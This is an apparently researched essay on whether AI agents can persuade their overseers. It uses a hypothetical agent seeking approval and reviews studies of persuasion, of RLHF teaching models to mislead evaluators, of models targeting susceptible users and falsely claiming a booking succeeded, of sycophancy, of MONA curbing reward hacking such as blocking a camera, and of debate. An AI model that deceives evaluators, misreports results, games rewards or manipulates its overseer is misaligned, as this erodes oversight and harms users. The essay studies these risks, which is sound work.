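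In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promoting moved only 7% that far, a difference the average doesn't show. Promoting persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give one up almost entirely. Hugh may be more likely to find a bad proposal plausible than to become certain that it is good. Arthur could still get it approved if Hugh approves anything that seems plausible enough.

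People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation with Claude, Gemini or Grok arguing for the theory, it rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of the rises was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. An overseer who must sign their name to an approval might be similarly cautious, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

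Participants' opinions of the AI gave no reliable sign that it was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the AI as less adversarial, and its arguments as stronger and more informative, when it was promoting a theory than when it was debunking one. The researchers suggest this is partly because a debunking model has to challenge beliefs that people find partly credible. In an analysis that pooled all four experiments, the debunking model got the higher ratings, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

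Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. Those who used AI often were harder to persuade, by about 4 points. More education made people slightly more resistant, and political views made no reliable difference. Based on these results, the best overseers would be people who use AI often and don't particularly trust it.

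## What makes a model more persuasive, and is the ability still rising?

The upper-hand claim holds only if designers can strengthen the overseer as fast as the agent improves. How hard that is depends on where persuasive ability comes from. If it came only from bigger models, designers would have some warning, because bigger models are expensive and developers plan them well ahead. If new instructions or a little extra training were enough to increase it, an agent that Hugh could handle in March might be too persuasive for him by April.

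Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested both possibilities in the 19-model study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one issue and explained their view in writing. A model then argued for that position. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes before rating the position again. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

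Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether conversation makes a model more persuasive, but in this one it clearly did. GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, a faster decline than in the experiment on college fees.

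### Bigger models

Researchers usually measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The largest model in the study, Grok-3, had roughly 60,000 times the compute of the smallest, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters. When Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasive effect against compute, the best fit was a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

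persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Going from ten times to a hundred times the compute adds the same 1.59 points as the first tenfold increase, though it takes far more compute.

This line reflects both model size and post-training, because the companies that train the largest models also post-train them in their own ways. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. To separate the two influences, the researchers gave a range of open models the same post-training for conversation, using 100,000 example dialogues. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among models that their developers had post-trained, it added 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the researchers couldn't tell whether size helped these models.

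The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although outside estimates suggest those models used about 5 and 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, respectively. It was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

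On the fitted line, a gain of 3.50 points would take about 160 times the compute, since 10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 160. OpenAI got that gain by updating an existing model. An overseer who becomes more careful only when a new generation of models is released could miss a change this large.

### Training a model to change minds

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company meant to make GPT-4o more persuasive, so Hackenburg and colleagues tried to produce the same kind of gain on purpose. They used two open models from Meta, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

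One method was to train the models to imitate the persuader in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The other method used a reward model that predicted changes of belief. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each participant's opinion before and after.
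2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to read an exchange up to a given point and predict how far the participant's opinion would move.
3. In a new conversation, whenever it was the persuader's turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 different replies instead of one.
4. The reward model scored each reply, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted change of belief.
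5. After the participant answered, the process started again, and the reward model now took that answer into account.

Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points on average across the two Llama models. It raised the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much compute.

The Llama models learned nothing from the reward model. The whole gain came from selection, as it did when Arthur put forward the best-rated of 100 proposals. A rough formula shows what it depends on. Suppose the replies a model might write at some point in a conversation vary in persuasive effect with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true effects. The highest of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so

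gain per turn ≈ 1.63 × ρ × *s*

If *s* is 0.6 points and ρ is 0.3 (both invented values), the gain is about 0.3 points per turn, or about 2 points over seven turns if the gains add up. A fairly poor predictor can therefore be useful, because it is used again at every turn.

The formula may also explain why the method did much less for models that their developers had already post-trained. It added 0.63 points on average with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and in the second experiment it added nothing measurable. Hackenburg and colleagues think these models may give more consistent answers, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. In the example, if the replies varied by only 0.2 points, the gain over seven turns would fall to about 0.7.

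They consider these gains a lower limit, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions. They also warn that people with little computing power could use the method to build a highly persuasive system from a small open model. That may understate the resources needed. The small model wrote the replies, but a copy of GPT-4o, specially trained on data from tens of thousands of paid participants, picked them, and someone with a laptop would have neither that copy nor the data.

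The reward model here predicted changes of belief because the researchers wanted to make a model more persuasive. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings are aiming for approval, which may or may not also make the chatbots more persuasive.

### Instructions and personal data

Instructions, as well as extra training, can make a model more persuasive. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to show that other people agreed, to argue like a member of Parliament, or to tie the position to the participant's moral values. Another described deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens.

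Telling the model to supply a lot of facts and evidence worked best. The average effect was 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from basic instructions that simply told it to be persuasive. The next-best instructions gained 1.37 points over the basic ones. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instructions, although human campaigners use both.

Facts may not be the best approach for every model. In an August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the benefit of instructing a model to use facts depended on the model.

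Personal data helped much less. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and giving the reward model those details when it chose replies. The details included age, gender, education, ideology, party and trust in AI. Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. This settles much of the uncertainty left by the debates with GPT-4.

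The result is somewhat reassuring for Hugh, because it suggests that Arthur would gain little from knowing his age or politics. But after a few months of working together, Arthur would also have a record of every proposal Hugh had approved or rejected and the reasons Hugh gave. No participant in this study had that kind of history with the model.

### How far the number of claims explains it

The instructions that made models most persuasive also led them to make the most fact-checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

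Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasive effect. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the link could be very weak or nearly perfect. In a separate analysis, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in effect across experimental conditions, and for 75% among the models that developers had post-trained.

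The researchers also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, training, instructions and personalization. These conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained 22.1 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. At 0.30 points per claim, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

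The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which by the same arithmetic would account for about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as choosing claims that met the participant's objections. Limiting how much Arthur writes would reduce the number of his claims, but it wouldn't stop a selection process from finding the few that work best on Hugh.

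### The cost in accuracy

The researchers checked the claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It rated 81% of them as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers gave similar ratings on a sample of 198 messages. All 198 came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

Accuracy fell in many of the conditions where persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations that the statistical model picked out, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, instead of the usual 16.0%.

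| What changed | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with the reward model choosing replies | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Llama 405B told to make up information | −0.73 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

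Model size doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. Yet GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier.

False claims might make a model more persuasive, or they might just be a side effect of making more claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of the ones it knows well. Hackenburg and colleagues have two pieces of evidence for a side effect. When they told Llama 405B to use made-up information (last row of the table), it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions in each experiment, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasiveness after accounting for the total number of claims.

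The first test is weak because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if false claims were very persuasive, such a small increase would have had little detectable effect on persuasion. The comparison across conditions is better evidence, though conditions with more false claims may also have differed in other ways.

The subject probably matters too. Political issues usually have real evidence on both sides, so a model can argue for either side without inventing anything. But GPT-4o lost more than half its persuasive effect on conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to be truthful. Hugh may face both situations. If Arthur defends a reasonable proposal that is still the wrong choice, removing his false claims may not make him less persuasive.

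### Is the ability still rising?

Language models are very likely more persuasive than they were in 2022, but few researchers have measured how fast they are improving. Measuring this requires running the same test on successive generations of models, with the same issues, the same kind of participants and the same instructions.

Comparing results from different studies is not a reliable way to tell whether models are becoming more persuasive. The average effect was 9.4 points in the 19-model study and 13.9 in the 2026 experiments against debaters and other human persuaders. But the later team used only strong models, told all of them to use facts, and held longer conversations about fewer issues. Each of these differences could raise the effect without any improvement in the models.

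Hölbling and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added studies to their average in order of year. The earliest studies suggested that models were somewhat less persuasive than people. Adding studies from 2024 and 2025 moved the average to about no difference, or slightly in the models' favor. They caution that this shift may reflect a change in the experiments, because newer ones more often let models hold conversations and use personal data.

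Some researchers test persuasion by having one model persuade another, which is cheaper than recruiting people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the opinions of a small Llama model more than smaller models did. But *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) found that going from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters within the Qwen family brought little improvement and sometimes a slight decline. The two results may not conflict, because that step is about a 13-fold increase in compute, which would add only about 2 points with human participants if it followed the trend among identically post-trained models. A model's opinions also may not change for the same reasons a person's would.

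One test that researchers have repeated on newer models measures willingness to persuade, not skill. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, examines whether models that are asked to persuade people on topics such as committing a crime will try to do so. Newer GPT and Claude models did better on this test than their predecessors, and newer Gemini models did worse. A model that refuses more often is safer against misuse, but its refusals don't show how persuasive it would be if it tried.

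The two versions of GPT-4o come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Participants talked with both in the same experiment, about the same set of issues, and the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive after less than eight months of development. But one pair of models from one company can't show whether the next update will add as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasiveness to keep rising in the near future, but developers may not be able to keep increasing compute, and there may be a psychological limit to how far a conversation can move people. Using a reward model to choose replies made leading models only slightly more persuasive. This could be an early sign of a psychological limit, or it could only mean that the replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

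### What governments and developers track

AISI, whose researchers took part in the 19-model study, also publishes a general survey of AI capabilities, which its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as the institute's first public overview of two years of testing. The persuasion chapter draws mostly on the 19-model study but simplifies some of the results. AISI writes that persuasiveness increases with scale in companies' own models as well as open ones, but the study's estimate for the companies' models was too uncertain to show whether it does. AISI also lists scale as a cause of lower accuracy, although the open models in the study became more accurate as they grew. AISI plans regular editions and could measure a trend by running the same experiment for each one.

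The same chapter covers a study of people who used chatbots to look up political questions. They learned about as much, and afterward believed about as little misinformation, as people who searched the internet themselves. The chatbots in that study were helping people find information, so the result doesn't conflict with the experiments in which models tried to persuade.

In 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its main rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It tracked four categories, including persuasion, each on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations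 of misuse.

The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no longer listed persuasion even among the capabilities it was still researching. An anonymous safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than risks such as chemical weapons. The 19-model study weakens the first argument, because a developer could run a similar experiment on an unreleased model with a few thousand volunteers. It is still hard to say how much harm a persuasive effect of a given number of points would do.

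New laws in California and the European Union have since brought the subject back in a limited form. To meet their requirements, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. OpenAI sets three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand.

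In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists changes to monitoring and safeguards during development, but none concerning persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 version to classify the company's new model.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Google marks the threshold as exploratory and doesn't say how many points would count as substantial. It runs early-warning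 tests with alert levels that a model should hit before it reaches the threshold. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the manipulation tests include human participants. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro are an example.

How well this works depends on when Google runs the tests. After post-training a new version of a model, Google uses factors such as its size and general benchmark scores to decide whether it needs a full new assessment. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, but differed by 3.50 points in persuasiveness. Google may also run lighter versions of its early-warning tests at this stage, which could catch such a change if they cover persuasion.

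Both companies focus mainly on manipulation of the public. Google lists manipulation under misuse, where someone uses a model against other people, and OpenAI's description centres on influence operations and election interference. Neither sets a threshold for an agent that persuades its own overseer. The closest rules are about control. Google tracks whether a model could get around basic oversight, and OpenAI's example for one of its loss-of-control tiers is a model that hides flaws in software well enough to survive expert review. Arthur's case for the hospital's booking software would fit neither description, because he hides nothing in the software and only has to persuade Hugh to approve it.

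## Does training on human approval teach models to persuade their judges?

In most of the experiments on opinions, researchers told the models to persuade, and in one case a reward model picked replies by how far they would shift beliefs. Companies that train chatbots on ratings ask only which replies people like. But a rating depends on what the rater believes about a reply, so a model can earn a higher rating by giving a better answer or by making a bad answer look good. Experiments show that training on ratings, or on automatic substitutes for them, can teach models to make bad answers look good, though this training isn't the only cause.

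### Why ratings reward what looks right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), distinguish three rewards. The first is correctness, which developers want but which can take several experts with no time limit to establish. The second is the approval of individual people in a hurry, which is easier to collect but still costs too much to gather for every reply in training. Developers therefore train on the third, an automatic stand-in for that approval, usually a reward model. It picks up the weaknesses of the people it imitates, such as a liking for long or assertive answers.

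Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a chatbot is asked a hard question, raters approve a correct answer 90% of the time, a wrong answer with a convincing explanation 60% of the time, and an admission that it doesn't know 10% of the time. If the model can find the correct answer, training pushes it to give that answer. If it can't, training pushes it towards the convincing wrong answer, which raters approve six times as often as an admission that it doesn't know. This can happen without the model aiming to deceive anyone. The problem is worst where answers are hard to check, because raters catch fewer of the wrong ones.

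### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small open models, each with 7 billion parameters. One, built on Llama 2, read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers could check both kinds of work because several people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of about 34 tests each.

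They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments for such answers, and once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

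People then judged replies from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

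| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong replies accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

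The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

If correctness didn't change, the increase in wrong replies accepted is half the sum of the changes in approval and in wrong verdicts. Accepting more wrong replies raises both, while rejecting more right ones lowers approval and raises wrong verdicts. For programs, the increase is (14.3 + 14.4) ÷ 2, or about 14 in every 100 programs, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the reward from judgements of arguments, evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin between the two answers.

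The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, most evaluators made more mistakes after the training, between 71% and 90% of them depending on the condition.

Before training, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot because it offered irrelevant evidence or started with one answer and ended with the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model began to write tangled, hard-to-read code. Evaluators then relied on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. Hugh's habit of looking for obvious mistakes would protect him less against a model trained this way.

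As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the damage came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is less surprising because the researchers modelled the reward on how their evaluators checked programs. The Chatbot Arena result is stronger evidence about ordinary training, since its users rated general conversations. The evaluators took no part in training, so what the models learned from an automatic reward carried over to real people. However, these are small models from 2024, and evaluators with more time or expertise might do better. Newer models can answer more questions correctly, so they depend less on misleading evaluators to win approval, but their remaining mistakes may be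 harder to spot.

Reading a model's internal activity may also help an overseer less than Christiano hoped. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that does this. It was nearly perfect at recognizing a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through training on reward.

### Learning whom to mislead

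A model usually has little information about its paid raters, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would use this information. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, much as people do with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

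In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted that encouragement. It also agreed with extreme political views and played down the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.

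Not every user would reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest sound advice. These descriptions implied that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the targeting also appeared without that clue.

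The researchers then tried two remedies. Mixing in up to 75% ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which is harder to detect. Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxic language, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. A company checking its model's average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

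When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning might reassure an overseer who read it. The researchers warn that it may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, and their analysis of it rests on selected examples rather than a count.

The training used only simulated users. The researchers chose how these users would react, and they admit that some of the reactions are unrealistic, such as a user who rates the chatbot better after enjoying something harmful that it encouraged. They argue that the result matters as long as a few real users would reward bad replies. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Experiments with real evaluators have shown only that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people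 in general, while the evidence that it teaches a model to single out susceptible people comes from simulations.

Hugh is more like one of these users than an anonymous rater, because Arthur would have a record of what Hugh has approved. Arthur could exploit that record even if Hugh were careless about only one subject.

### Agreeing with the judge

Persuasion changes the judge's opinion, whereas a sycophantic model earns approval by agreeing with it. If Hugh already likes the hospital's new booking software, Arthur can win his approval just by agreeing, and Hugh may take the agreement as confirmation.

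Early research by Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies. Many researchers therefore came to see training on ratings as the cause of sycophancy.

A well-known failure seemed to confirm this. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

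OpenAI's checks before release relied on approval too. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to let poor behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. The episode is evidence from real users that ratings can make a model worse, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

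### Whether ratings are the cause

To find out when sycophancy appears, researchers need a copy of the model from each stage of training, which few developers publish. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three open models that have such copies, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model after it had learned to predict text, after it had learned from example conversations, and after it had trained on pairs of replies with one marked as better. Two of the models then went through a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

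The researchers used three tests. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, with 50% as the neutral score. The last covers social sycophancy, such as validating people who ask for advice or accepting their assumptions without question. These are the scores averaged across the three models:

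| Test | After learning to predict text | After example conversations | After preferred replies | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from preferred replies. That training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final training stage, one of the largest later increases, even though that stage rewards checkable answers rather than approval.

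Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, confirmed that strengthening it generally made models more sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. In all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most consisted of example conversations. Training also included 7 to 43 times as many of these examples as pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

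Human approval may still have played a part. Other language models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example conversations, so some of the agreeableness could come from that training. The preferred replies also triggered the sycophantic pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three models, so the ratings did favour it. Yang and colleagues note that their results may not apply to larger models. On this evidence, ratings reinforce sycophancy but aren't its main source, and an overseer who stopped training on ratings would still have a sycophantic agent.

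Sycophancy is hard to measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that asking a model "are you sure?" changed its answer in 46% of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A changed answer isn't always sycophancy, since the first answer may have been uncertain. The same paper warns that researchers usually have an automated judge score sycophancy without checking its scores against people's perceptions.

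*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) avoids part of this problem by wording the same question to lean one way or the other and measuring how far a model's answer moves. In the six models tested, sycophancy increased as the user sounded more certain. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the model still responded to real evidence. Hugh could therefore get more honest advice if he hid his own opinion, or at least didn't sound sure of it.

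### What MONA prevents

MONA, which trains an agent on an overseer's approval of each step, stopped a model from passing hidden signals to itself in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues report two more tests.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. The reward for the tests checked whether each was correct, but not whether together they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held out. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better, although both versions received the same feedback. MONA applied each reward only to the step that earned it, so writing easy tests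 brought the model no later reward.

The other test was a simple game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers let the agent plan further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. A designer with a poor overseer therefore has to choose between an agent that can't complete the task and one that may cheat.

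MONA limits an agent to actions whose value its overseer can recognize, as approval limits Arthur at chess. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unlikely to produce anything like AlphaGo's winning move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes developers can still usually detect and correct.

MONA also doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't solve sycophancy, because one flattering reply can earn a high rating. It also wouldn't prevent the convincing wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where evaluators judged each reply separately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, and using other methods to improve the evaluation. How well MONA works on a persuasive agent therefore depends on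 how accurately Hugh can judge each proposal.

### Who supplies the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task himself and approves actions that would help him do so.
2. He estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
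3. He asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. He finishes the task himself, in a simulation or for real, and bases his approval on the result.
5. He lets an AI finish the task in a simulation and judges the result.
6. He lets the agent finish the task for real and rewards it for the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

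They expect that estimating an action's usefulness will often be the best choice, since judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. Asking a better forecaster allows more ambitious plans but can bring the cheating back. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

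Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the camera game to study a further problem, that real approval will usually come from an imperfect predictor. In the data Google DeepMind had released, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning and never under MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two small models trained on examples. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to honest play, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating. The reward was the difference between the two estimates.

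In Heath's best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath thinks it hadn't trained for long enough. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work. The agent may not have had time to learn to cheat either, so the result leaves open whether learned approval is safe.

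In all of these MONA experiments, a program or another language model gave the approval, so the agent had no human overseer to persuade.

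## Can overseers be helped to resist persuasion?

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged a persuasive model alone, with nobody to argue the other side and little chance to check its claims. Real overseers can have help, and researchers have tested several kinds. Most of the evidence concerns debate, in which a second model argues against the first.

### Two advisers instead of one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question before a less knowledgeable judge, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

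Debate is one way to bring out facts that an agent would rather omit. If Arthur argues for the hospital's booking software, he has no reason to mention the lost appointments, but an opponent who knows about them and wants to win does.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with human debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, who argued about hard questions on science-fiction stories that the judge wasn't allowed to read. Each debater defended one answer and could show the judge short passages from the story, which the website marked as genuine. Together, the two could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This arrangement, called consultancy, stands in for the worst case of training on human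 ratings, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones.

The researchers scored judges on a formula that rewarded accuracy and penalized length:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% added 0.17 to the score, enough to offset the penalty for three more rounds.

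Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, and debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistakes after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With a single adviser, 52% of the mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Better debaters should miss less, but better advisers should cause more mistakes by obscuring evidence.

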